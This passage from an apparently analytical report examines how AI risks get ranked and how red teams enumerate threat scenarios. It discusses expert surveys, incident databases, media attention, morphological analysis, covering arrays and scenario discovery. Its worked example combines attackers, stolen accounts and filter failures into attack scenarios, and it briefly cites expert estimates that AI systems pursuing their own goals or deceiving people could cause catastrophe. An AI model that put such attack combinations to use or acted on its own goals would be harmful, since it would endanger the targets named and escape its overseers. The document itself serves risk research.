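| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

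"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can do things such as design weapons or deceive people, whether or not anyone intends harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

In the first scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical measures, five remained at 10% or higher. Two of those five, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), were not among the five most severe in the first scenario.

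Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth risks in the table, so their order means little. The average score is also a poor measure of expected harm, because each level of the scale represents losses roughly a hundred times larger than the one below. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an equal chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. The first would cause financial losses of at most $100 million, while the second would cause at least $50 billion on average.

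Scoring by average severity favors risks that reliably cause moderate harm over those that might cause a disaster. Experts gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than the chance they gave for false information. Yet these systems are not among the top five risks by average severity, which include false information.

The probabilities may also all be too high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and some overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits two of the categories. But support theory predicts that people who judge the parts of a problem separately will give estimates that add up to too much, and nobody asked this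 panel to estimate the total.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger disasters (for example, about 800 million deaths instead of 1 million). Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each participant rated only the subjects they had chosen to work on.

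If every estimate is too high by a similar factor, the ranking is still useful, but arguments that depend on the percentages themselves are not. For example, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the survey, points out that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a strong case for action if the true figure is 10%, but a much weaker one if it is 0.5%.

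The panel also rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to these risks, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. The people who choose which scenarios to test may therefore not experience many of the harms themselves, which would make their own memories a poor guide to what to test.

### Concern compared with estimated severity

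Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Each risk would have received 12.5% if everyone had picked three at random, so no risk dominated.

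Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot or trusting one in a medical emergency, ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because people choose risks outside their field that stand out to them. They also suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

The timing fits the first explanation. News reports about people developing delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT were common in 2025, when the survey took place. But the two rankings come from different groups, because all 272 respondents could name overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it could rate its severity. The gap might mean that outsiders overrate overreliance because of the news, that specialists underrate it, or that the two groups have different values.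 The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the 111 specialists chose it as a top concern more or less often than everyone else.

The severity scale could produce the gap even if nobody's judgment were biased. None of its ten kinds of harm fits loneliness, emotional dependence or the loss of social ties, which are central to this risk. People may also answer the two questions differently because they worry most about harms they are sure of. One panelist chose unequal performance across groups, loss of consensus reality and fraud on the grounds that all three were already happening. Many severity scores also cluster near the middle of the scale, so a small difference can move a risk several places.

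Which concerns rank highest depends on how the survey divided the risks. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both. If the survey had combined them, they might well have ranked first, ahead of weapons. Splitting weapons and cyberattacks into two risks might have pushed both down the list.

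Saeri and colleagues mention another possible bias, in the severity estimates themselves. Experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster that kills a million people than a gradual economic change that does as much damage. Similarly, in the experiment on an invented disease, people thought they were less likely to catch it when they struggled to imagine the symptoms. The survey gave everyone the same descriptions, so it can't show how much ease of imagining affected the estimates.

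### Victim stories and extinction headlines

Researchers have tested the influence of vivid stories about AI more directly, but on the public. The post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, which Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Each person read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories described an individual victim and half gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Participants reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

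All the stories raised concern, and those with an individual victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points (standard error 0.03). On a five-point scale, for example, that would be 1.5% of the full range. Such a small effect could change the order of two risks only if they were already almost tied.

Readers also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and this accounted for about two thirds of the effect (0.04 of the 0.06 points). The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This does not prove that vividness caused the effect, because the experiment randomly assigned the stories but not how vivid people found them. People may call a story vivid because it worried them. A story about one person also contains different facts from a set of statistics, a problem Taylor and Thompson had raised about earlier vividness experiments.

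Ward's team recommends that anyone who wants the public to take AI risks seriously tell vivid stories, ideally about identifiable people. They acknowledge that this is difficult for existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival), which could affect billions of people and have not happened yet, but they still advise it. The most compelling story in their experiment was an invented one about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. They do not judge whether more concern would be good, and they note that vivid stories can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

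This advice is reasonable for a campaigner who has good evidence that people underrate a danger. It is less helpful to a committee that receives briefings from several campaigners who all follow it, because the committee may then rank the threats partly by how well the briefings are written.

Dramatic subjects don't always get attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.), a study of 16 concerns about AI, reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most.

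Talk of extinction might still make people care less about the harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI causing a catastrophe, about current problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group:

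| Question | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause existential harm? (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Could AI cause immediate harm? (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How likely are immediate harms? (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious would immediate harms be? (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people more worried about existential risks. Only one result, the drop of 0.42, is consistent with the headlines distracting people from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses and corrected for the chance that some would look true by luck. After this correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. These mixed results are less definite than the paper's title, but they do count against a large or reliable distraction effect.

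Participants in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equally serious if they happened. Existential harms include human extinction, so the similar seriousness ratings suggest that people don't use a ten-point scale to reflect the number of victims.

The questions also let people rate both kinds of harm eight out of ten, whereas a ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experimental evidence does not settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

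### What gets into an incident database

The main records of AI harm depend on the press, so they may not be more objective than surveys. Members of the public send news reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors combine reports about the same event into one entry. The database's editorial guide requires a specific event that would not have happened without AI, and harm beyond ordinary friction. These rules exclude vague complaints, but also many gradual harms, because a slow decline in job quality, for example, may never produce a specific event.

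The number of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports for TIME, and the total for 2025 had passed that of 2024 by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of that coverage:

entries = incidents × share that journalists report × share of those that someone submits

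Suppose self-driving cars cause ten fatal crashes in a year and nine reach the database. Criminals also commit 900 frauds with cloned voices, but only 1% of them, also nine, reach it. The database would make the two problems look equally common. If a fraud against a celebrity then leads journalists to look for similar cases and the share rises to 3%, the number of fraud entries will triple even though the number of frauds stays the same.

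In an analysis, the AI Incident Database's own staff list political bias, conflicts of interest and what readers want to read among the things that may shape coverage of AI incidents. Journalists often can't find out which AI system criminals used. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, which limits how much a company can learn about its own models from the record.

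The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that collects its entries automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. It listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards by late 2026. Hazards can include warnings, such as an October 2026 entry on officials from the OECD and the International Monetary Fund warning that AI may widen inequality. The count can therefore rise when more people talk about a danger, even if nobody has been harmed.

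The OECD also notes that AI incidents have received more media attention recently but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which can happen if AI reporting overall has grown faster. Measuring risk would require dividing the number of incidents by how much people use AI, and neither figure does this.

News reports contain information that laboratory tests lack. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) argues that journalists describe harms in their full social setting, including how people and institutions interact with an AI system. A red team could use such reports to find scenarios it had not thought of, as long as it doesn't rank those scenarios by the number of reports about them.

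*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that 39% of incidents in the AI Incident Database harmed members of the public, 35% harmed users and 34% harmed vulnerable people, with some overlap. These figures agree with the experts' view that users and the public are most at risk, but they are only weak confirmation because the experts probably read the same news.

### Attention after particular events

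Media attention shifts among AI risks over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some came and went. Booth describes similar changes in the AI Incident Database. Reports of people using AI for malicious purposes, especially scams and disinformation, rose eightfold from 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

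Journalists may have reported less discrimination by AI that year because the problem was no longer new, rather than because it became less common. Atherton worries about present harms becoming "part of the background noise". The researcher Simon Mylius says that losses of privacy and rights are harder to see in a single incident, though they add up to serious harm. Some of the changes may also be sorting errors, because Mylius and his colleagues used a language model to sort the incidents by type and have not yet fully validated the method.

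Attention sometimes follows a real increase in harm. In late December 2025, xAI updated its chatbot Grok, and users began making sexualized images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the UK's media regulator opened an investigation. The UK government said it would bring into force a law against creating such images without consent. A regulator who ranked deepfakes higher that January would have been responding to a measurable change, though the events were also recent and shocking.

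The burst of attention in September 2026 began differently, when some current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic said they believed there was a real risk of AI wiping out humanity. Extensive media coverage followed. In the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), Duncan Weldon observes that AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream" within a couple of weeks. He adds that cynics can see why AI companies might want to talk up their technology before selling shares to the public.

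The employees' remarks may have been evidence of how dangerous AI is, since people inside a company know things that outsiders don't, but the remarks did not make AI any more dangerous. Well-known AI scientists had already signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in 2023, so anyone who had followed the subject had less reason to change their mind than the sudden coverage suggested.

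Weldon also describes how investors' fears changed over 18 to 24 months. At first they worried that AI would not work well enough to justify its cost. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked so well that it would ruin software companies, and by September they were worried about overpriced shares. This could be a recency effect, with each new story displacing the last, or a sensible response to a fast-changing technology. To tell which, researchers would need to compare attention over those months with a measure of the risk that doesn't come from the news, such as insurance claims or police records of fraud.

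### Whether catastrophes or familiar harms get too much attention

Many critics believe that attention to dramatic AI catastrophes is crowding out ordinary harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such ideas already influence policy. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a 2023 speech. A California bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from AI models that did not yet exist, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

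These examples show that politicians paid more attention to catastrophic risks, but not that they paid less to other risks. If spending on catastrophic AI risks rose from $10 million to $60 million and spending on other AI risks rose from $90 million to $140 million, the other risks' share would fall from 90% to 70%. People working on those risks might feel neglected even though their funding had grown. The mapping of governance documents by Georgetown's CSET also gives the critics little support, because security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency were among the most common topics.

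*Big bang, low bar* replies to the critics that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study existential risks, but it doesn't show how much of a limited budget they should get.

The opposite suspicion is that familiar harms crowd out unprecedented ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects arguments about AI risk. Six speakers said that complacency and denial were delaying safety work, in part because no catastrophe has happened yet, while only one said that speculation obscured present harms. These counts are not evidence of which argument is right.

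Davies and Roy-Stang explain how this might happen inside a company. A team preparing to launch a product may concentrate on the obvious harms, set its safety goals around them, and never look for others. Repetition could further distort judgments of risk, because people tend to believe statements they have heard many times. Constant headlines about extinction could make AI seem more dangerous than it is, and repeated assurances from companies could make it seem safer.

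Davies and Roy-Stang suggest remedies that take little effort. Teams could write down several possible risks before choosing which to work on, and policymakers could each receive the same list of options in a different random order, so no option benefits from always being first or last. Their review contains no new data on AI. They started from published lists of biases, kept those that seemed relevant, and dropped the ones with weak evidence or no convincing example.

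Incident databases give the second suspicion some support. They record only events that have happened, so a team that took its scenarios only from them would miss every unprecedented danger. The survey by Saeri and colleagues doesn't clearly favor either side. Weapons and cyberattacks, which are easy to imagine as a film, ranked near the top for both concern and severity. Overreliance, a familiar harm that was in the news, ranked much higher for concern than for severity. Competitive dynamics, which is abstract and hard to turn into a story, was in the top five for severity but not for concern.

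Very little of this evidence tests whether experts' priorities are biased. The experiments by Ward's team and by Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, and Saeri and colleagues did not vary how they described the risks to their expert panel. That panel also included few decision-makers. Of the 227 experts who named a type of employer, nine worked for a leading AI company and twelve for a government.

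## Morphological analysis and other systematic enumeration

Morphological analysis lists scenarios by mechanically combining the values of several variables, so the list depends less on which dangers people happen to remember. The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it at the California Institute of Technology and promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974. He applied it to rocket engines, the classification of objects in space, and the law of space travel. He called it "totality research" because he wanted to derive every solution to a problem and dismiss none in advance.

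In morphological analysis, an analyst chooses the dimensions of a problem, lists the values each one can take, crosses out pairs of values that can't occur together, and studies the combinations that remain. This is practical by hand only for small problems. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes a study of Sweden's bomb shelters with ten dimensions and more than 500,000 combinations. The Swedish Defence Research Agency, where Ritchey worked, developed software for the method in 1995, and he has since used it in more than 100 projects.

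### A worked example

Suppose a team studying AI-assisted attacks chooses five dimensions with four values each:

| Actor | Access to the AI model | Method | Target | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Ordinary account | Deceptive emails | Hospital | Model believes a false excuse |
| Criminal group | Stolen account | Cloned voices | Bank | Developer's filter misses the request |
| State intelligence service | Downloaded copy | New malware | Water utility | Developer ignores a warning about the user |
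| Employee of the target | Another company's app | Known software flaws | Government ministry | Target ignores a security alert |

Taking one value from each column gives 4⁵ = 1,024 scenarios. The team doesn't have to judge them one by one, because a scenario that contains an impossible pair is itself impossible. Five dimensions form ten pairs of dimensions, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the team makes 160 judgements. In general, k dimensions with v values each need

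½ × k × (k − 1) × v²

judgements. The saving grows quickly. With nine dimensions of four values there are 262,144 scenarios but only 576 pairs. At one minute each, the pairs would take less than ten hours and the scenarios about six months without sleep.

In the example, "downloaded copy" and "developer's filter misses the request" can't go together, because a downloaded copy bypasses that filter. Ruling out that pair removes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 scenarios, one for each combination of actor, method and target. The developer also can't watch the users of a downloaded copy, so ruling out its pairing with "developer ignores a warning about the user" removes another 64 and leaves 896. If the team then decides that lone amateurs don't attack water utilities, that removes only 56 more, because 8 of the 64 scenarios with that pair were already removed.

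A few dozen such judgements can eliminate most of the scenarios. If the team crossed out 32 of the 160 pairs at random, about 100 of the 1,024 scenarios would remain on average. In most real projects, between 1% and 10% remain, according to *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015).

### How bias gets into the pair judgements

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for crossing out a pair of values. The two may contradict each other by definition, as with the downloaded copy and the filter. The combination may be impossible or very unlikely given what people know about the world, as with the amateur and the water utility. Or people may object to it, as Swedish fire chiefs did when they thought it bad policy to give expensive equipment to rescue services that hadn't trained with it. Such objections are useful for planning a rescue service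 but have little place in a list of threats, since attackers don't care what defenders find acceptable.

The second reason is the risky one, because a team that can't recall an amateur attacking a water utility may cross out the pair and lose all 64 scenarios that contain it, including those in which an AI model finds the software flaws for the amateur. The team often wants to test whether AI lets amateurs do what only experts could do before, and a judgement based on past attacks would settle that question before any test.

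Ritchey's version of the method has a middle mark for pairs that are possible but far-fetched, and a "wild card" flag for those that new technology might make possible. A team working on AI threats could cross out only the contradictions and flag everything else, but it would then have more scenarios to deal with. Ritchey finds that models of the distant future often keep a large share of their combinations, because people can't confidently rule much out.

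Judging only pairs can also let impossible scenarios through. An amateur can use a downloaded model, an expert can write new malware with a downloaded model, and an amateur may be able to write it with a stronger online model. Each pair is therefore possible, but an amateur with only the downloaded model may still fail. This error is less serious than the first because the scenario stays on the list, where someone can notice the problem.

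Ritchey advises teams to write down the reason for each judgement as they make it and to use an outside facilitator with no stake in the result. He also keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate.

### Covering arrays

Even a hundred scenarios may be too many to test by hand. Software testers have a similar problem, since a program with many settings has far more combinations than anyone can try. One solution is a covering array, a set of tests chosen so that every combination of values on any two dimensions (or any three, or more) appears at least once. With two actors, two methods and two targets there are eight scenarios, and these four contain every pair:

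| Actor | Method | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Emails | Hospital |
| Amateur | Cloned voices | Bank |
| Criminal group | Emails | Bank |
| Criminal group | Cloned voices | Hospital |

In the larger example, 16 well-chosen scenarios out of the 1,024 contain all 160 pairs. No smaller set could, because any two dimensions have 16 pairs between them and each scenario contains only one of those. Each scenario contains ten pairs in total, so every pair appears exactly once in the set of 16. If one of the 16 contains a forbidden pair, the team can replace it with two scenarios that each keep one of the two clashing values, which brings the total to 17.

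The cost rises steeply for larger combinations:

| Every combination of | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 2 values | 16 |
| 3 values | 64 |
| 4 values | 256 |
| 5 values | 1,024 |

In the earlier hospital example, a set of 48 of the 960 scenarios contains every pair. At one working day per scenario, a team could finish the set in under ten weeks, compared with nearly four years for all 960.

The number of tests in a covering array grows slowly as dimensions are added, but quickly as values are added to each dimension. For n dimensions with v values each, the number of tests needed to include every combination of t values grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ × log n. NIST therefore recommends keeping the number of values on each dimension below about ten, and has produced test sets for more than 2,000 dimensions. A team that is unsure whether a dimension matters can usually include it without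 adding many tests.

### Whether AI harms depend on few factors

Covering arrays work well for software because most failures need only one or two conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarizes studies from 1999 to 2004 that counted how many conditions had to coincide for a program to fail. Failures became rarer as the number of required conditions rose, and NIST has not seen one that needed more than six. Testing every pair is often not enough, however. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which it would have found between 50% and 97% of faults, and describe a medical device that failed only when four conditions coincided, including the passage of 31 days. In several studies, tests of every combination of four to six values found all the faults that exhaustive testing found.

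These counts come from ordinary software such as web browsers, servers, databases and medical devices. As a clue to the pattern, Kuhn (2016) points out that it resembles the distribution of conditions in the code, where most "if" statements check only one or two things. The software around a language model, such as its filters and account permissions, contains such statements, so the pattern may well hold there. But whether the model itself helps a user can depend on the wording of the request and everything earlier in the conversation, and the model doesn't decide by checking a short list of explicit conditions.

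A model can also respond differently to the same prompt from one attempt to the next. If it gives dangerous help one time in ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time, and a team needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running each of the 16 scenarios 29 times takes 464 attempts, which is still manageable if a program can run and score them.

A model failure is also only one step toward harm. In the hospital attack, two factors may be enough to make a chatbot write the email, but many more have to coincide before anyone gets hurt. A covering array is therefore better for finding weaknesses in a model than for deciding which threats matter most. The 16 scenarios differ from one another as much as possible, but some may be trivial.

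### Two sets of AI futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a variant of morphological analysis to describe how advanced AI might develop. Their 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the strength of governance, had three or four values each, making 15,116,544 possible combinations. Specialists rated each value separately, in 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings for two values at a time to produce 1,120 scored pairs, and an algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores into four clusters. They developed the clusters into four futures, ranging from a slow, decentralized one with little impact to the sudden arrival of very powerful AI during an arms race.

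Most of the drop from 15 million to 1,120 came from counting pairs instead of whole scenarios, not from ruling scenarios out. A bigger problem is that each pair's likelihood is the average of its two values' scores. AI with broadly human abilities scored 0.51 and rapid progress driven by competition scored 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. If these scores are probabilities, the formula builds in the conjunction fallacy, because the chance of both can't be higher than 0.51 and would be 0.28 if the two were independent. Sorting by score also groups values that respondents rated about equally likely and serious, but similar ratings don't show that the values would occur in the same future. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since respondents gave their highest likelihood to general AI arriving in 20 to 40 years.

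The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, relied more on discussion for its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). The team began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important for policy and fairly independent of one another. Each was framed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. After comments from 20 outside experts, it published five scenarios, some with more than one ending: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

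With yes-or-no questions, ruling out a pair of answers removes a quarter of all combinations. The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not see AI as urgent enough. But a government might join a race because it expects a breakthrough, before one has happened. The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. These two decisions leave 288 of the 512 combinations.

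The second decision is defensible for a report meant to help officials prepare, but readers who see that every future with powerful downloadable models includes large-scale misuse may take this as a finding about such models rather than a choice about what to write. The centre gave no likelihoods for its scenarios, so readers can't correct for that choice.

The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but added a second ending, a long standoff, after outside reviewers objected. It also added an ending to Take-off after the Chinese company DeepSeek and others released strong downloadable models. This later addition might be a recency effect or a sensible response to new evidence about how far ahead American companies were.

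### SaferAI's selection from 560 combinations

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI had a narrower aim: to find a manageable set of cyberattack scenarios whose probabilities they could later estimate. They combined three dimensions from existing lists: five levels of attacker, from amateur hackers to the most capable states; targets, based on official lists of critical infrastructure; and types of attack, or vectors. This produced 560 combinations.

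They then chose among these using five principles. Scenarios should be plausible and, where data exist, reflect what each kind of attacker has commonly done. The selection should also include cases where a model's capabilities are likely to matter most, cases where AI lets attackers do much more of something (throughput), and cases that AI makes possible for the first time (novelty). Cybersecurity experts checked the choices.

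Using historical data is better than relying on memory, and past frequency is evidence about future frequency. But records of attacks, like the AI incident databases, contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Analysts who avoid the availability heuristic in their own thinking may still inherit it from the journalists and companies that created the records. The records also mostly describe what attackers did with older tools.

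This problem is worse with pruning than with ranking. A scenario ranked 300th is still on the list, and someone can move it up when new evidence arrives. A team that has dropped a scenario may not model or test it, so the team is less likely to find evidence that dropping it was a mistake.

The plausibility rule has the same weakness that appeared in the example of the amateur and the water utility. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs, who typically do not attack well-guarded defense targets. That is true of amateurs without AI, but a model that enabled them to attack such targets would be among the most alarming a company could build. The capability rule is somewhat circular, because analysts have to guess where AI helps attackers most before they have measured it.

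Looking for novel scenarios partly addresses these problems. Murray and colleagues add a few unusual elements to historically common scenarios and look for attacks that were impossible before, for example because AI lets an attacker probe defenses faster and more widely. A scenario can therefore get onto the list without a track record. But people still have to think of the novel scenarios, and the first ones that come to mind may be the vivid ones. The two targets that Murray and colleagues mention, electrical grids and the banking system, are both vivid. They also don't say how many novel scenarios the list should include.

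A team can test its pruning rules by carefully studying a random sample of the combinations it rejected. If a team keeps 20 of the 560, for example, it could draw another 20 at random from the remaining 540. If several turn out to be serious, the rules are rejecting too many serious scenarios. If none do, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the rejected scenarios are serious. That could still be around 75 scenarios, so a sample of this size would reveal a problem only if the pruning was bad.

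Experts could review the rejected scenarios as well as the chosen ones. An expert who sees only 20 sensible scenarios may approve them without noticing a gap, much as the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment underrated the causes missing from their diagram.

Murray and colleagues want their scenarios to represent enough of the risk for a developer to decide whether to release a model. But choosing the most important scenarios doesn't make them representative. Adding up the risk from the 20 chosen scenarios gives a minimum for the total, because it leaves out the other 540. Multiplying their average risk by 560 would probably give far too high a total, because the team picked those 20 for being unusually common or dangerous.

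### Starting from the AI system

A list of attackers, targets and vectors leaves out harms that have no attacker. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead. They divide its features into capabilities (what it can do), domain knowledge (what it knows about, such as biology) and affordances (what it has access to, such as the internet). A fourth category covers the parts of society or nature that could be harmed. They break each category down through five levels to individual hazards.

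Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so they have assessors sample hazards from several directions. Assessors take one feature of the AI system at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, and ask what new harms this would allow if everything else stayed the same. They look for harms from dangerous things the system does well and from useful things it does badly. They also consider how pairs of features could combine.

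That last step is important. In the five-dimension example, a team that starts from one scenario and changes a single value at a time also ends up with 16 scenarios, but these contain only 70 of the 160 pairs, while the 16 in a covering array contain all of them.

For combinations of three or more features, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known threats and ideas rather than going through every combination. They also suggest filling in the lowest level of the list from incident databases and published catalogues. This is practical, but the most specific and complicated scenarios then come from the sources most affected by news coverage and memory. Murray and colleagues complain that the approach, though systematic, may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

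Chin works in the opposite order, choosing his six risks first and then placing them on his seven dimensions. For some risks he marks a dimension as "variable". Even if "variable" counts as every possible value, the six risks cover at most 40 of the 192 combinations.

The empty combinations can suggest scenarios that a list of familiar risks leaves out. None of Chin's risks, for example, combines a person who means harm with an AI system that fails, though a quarter of the 192 combinations do. A criminal group might use AI to write malware for an attack on one company, and a mistake in the code might let it spread to hospitals the group never meant to attack. A team that tests only whether a model can write working malware would miss that danger. Many of the other empty combinations may be impossible or harmless, but checking them takes little time.

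### Dimensions nobody thought of

If the team in the worked example doesn't think to include timing as a dimension, none of its 1,024 scenarios will distinguish an attack on a workday from one on a holiday weekend, when few people are at work to stop it. Ritchey's software requires a value such as "none of the above" when nothing listed on a dimension fits. That value covers possibilities missing from a listed dimension, but it doesn't help when the whole dimension is missing.

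Past incidents can reveal some of the gaps. If a team can't place a real incident in its table, the table needs another value. If two incidents have the same combination of values but call for completely different defenses, the table probably needs another dimension. This works only for dangers that resemble something in the record. For the others, two teams, preferably with different training, could draw up their dimensions separately and compare them, since people who share a profession may leave out the same things.

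A long list can make the gaps harder to see. A committee that has worked through 1,024 scenarios may feel it has considered everything, even if they all involve a deliberate attack and the real danger is an accident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind when they don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labor market disruption.

### Evidence that enumeration improves decisions

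The best evidence comes from software testing, where researchers can count the faults each method finds. NIST told the trade publication Dark Reading that covering arrays had matched exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. Nobody can make this comparison for AI threats, because there is no complete list of real dangers.

Morphological analysis has weaker support. Ritchey's hundred projects show that organizations find it useful enough to pay for, but not that it improves their decisions. He argues that it exposes vague ideas, because people can't judge whether two values are compatible until they agree on what the values mean. He also reports that giving identical tables to different groups and comparing their judgements was informative, but he doesn't say in his 2002 overview how often the groups agreed.

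Two competent groups could give a red team noticeably different lists of scenarios even if they disagree on only a few pairs, because small differences multiply. Suppose they judge the 160 pairs in the example and agree on 152 of them, or 95%. If the second group crosses out the other eight and the first group doesn't, the second will keep only about 59% of the scenarios that the first keeps, assuming the eight pairs are scattered at random.

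A randomized trial could measure the benefit more directly. Some teams would list AI threats with the method, and others would brainstorm for the same number of hours. A year or two later, researchers would check which lists included the kinds of incident that had since occurred. Both groups would have to submit lists of the same length, because otherwise the teams with 1,024 combinations would match more incidents simply by listing more threats.

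## Scenario discovery with simulation models

Scenario discovery can show which scenarios would defeat a particular plan, whereas morphological analysis can list a thousand scenarios without identifying these. It requires a simulation model, a computer program that calculates an outcome from a set of assumed conditions. Analysts run the model many times under different conditions and use an algorithm to find what the runs in which the plan fails have in common.

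### Starting from a plan

Scenario discovery is one step in robust decision making, a method from the American research organization RAND. Policy analysts more often "predict then act", which means they settle on the most likely future and choose the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) argue in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that this goes wrong when nobody can predict well. People either argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or agree on a forecast and choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong.

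Robust decision making runs the analysis in the other direction:

1. Decision makers propose a plan and say what it should achieve and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each combination is one possible future.
3. They mark the runs in which the plan misses its goals and look for the conditions those runs share. This is scenario discovery.
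4. They compare changes that might prevent the failures, and test the revised plan in the same way.

The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best for any one of them.

Governments usually choose their scenarios first. In July 2026, for example, the UK's Government Office for Science set out five AI scenarios for testing policies, as Aldane (2026) reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Five scenarios are easy to discuss, but they may all miss the conditions under which a given policy fails. If a policy fails in 20% of possible futures, five futures picked at random will miss every failure 33% of the time (0.8⁵). People who choose scenarios carefully should do better than chance, but they can't choose them to test the weak points of a policy that nobody has proposed yet.

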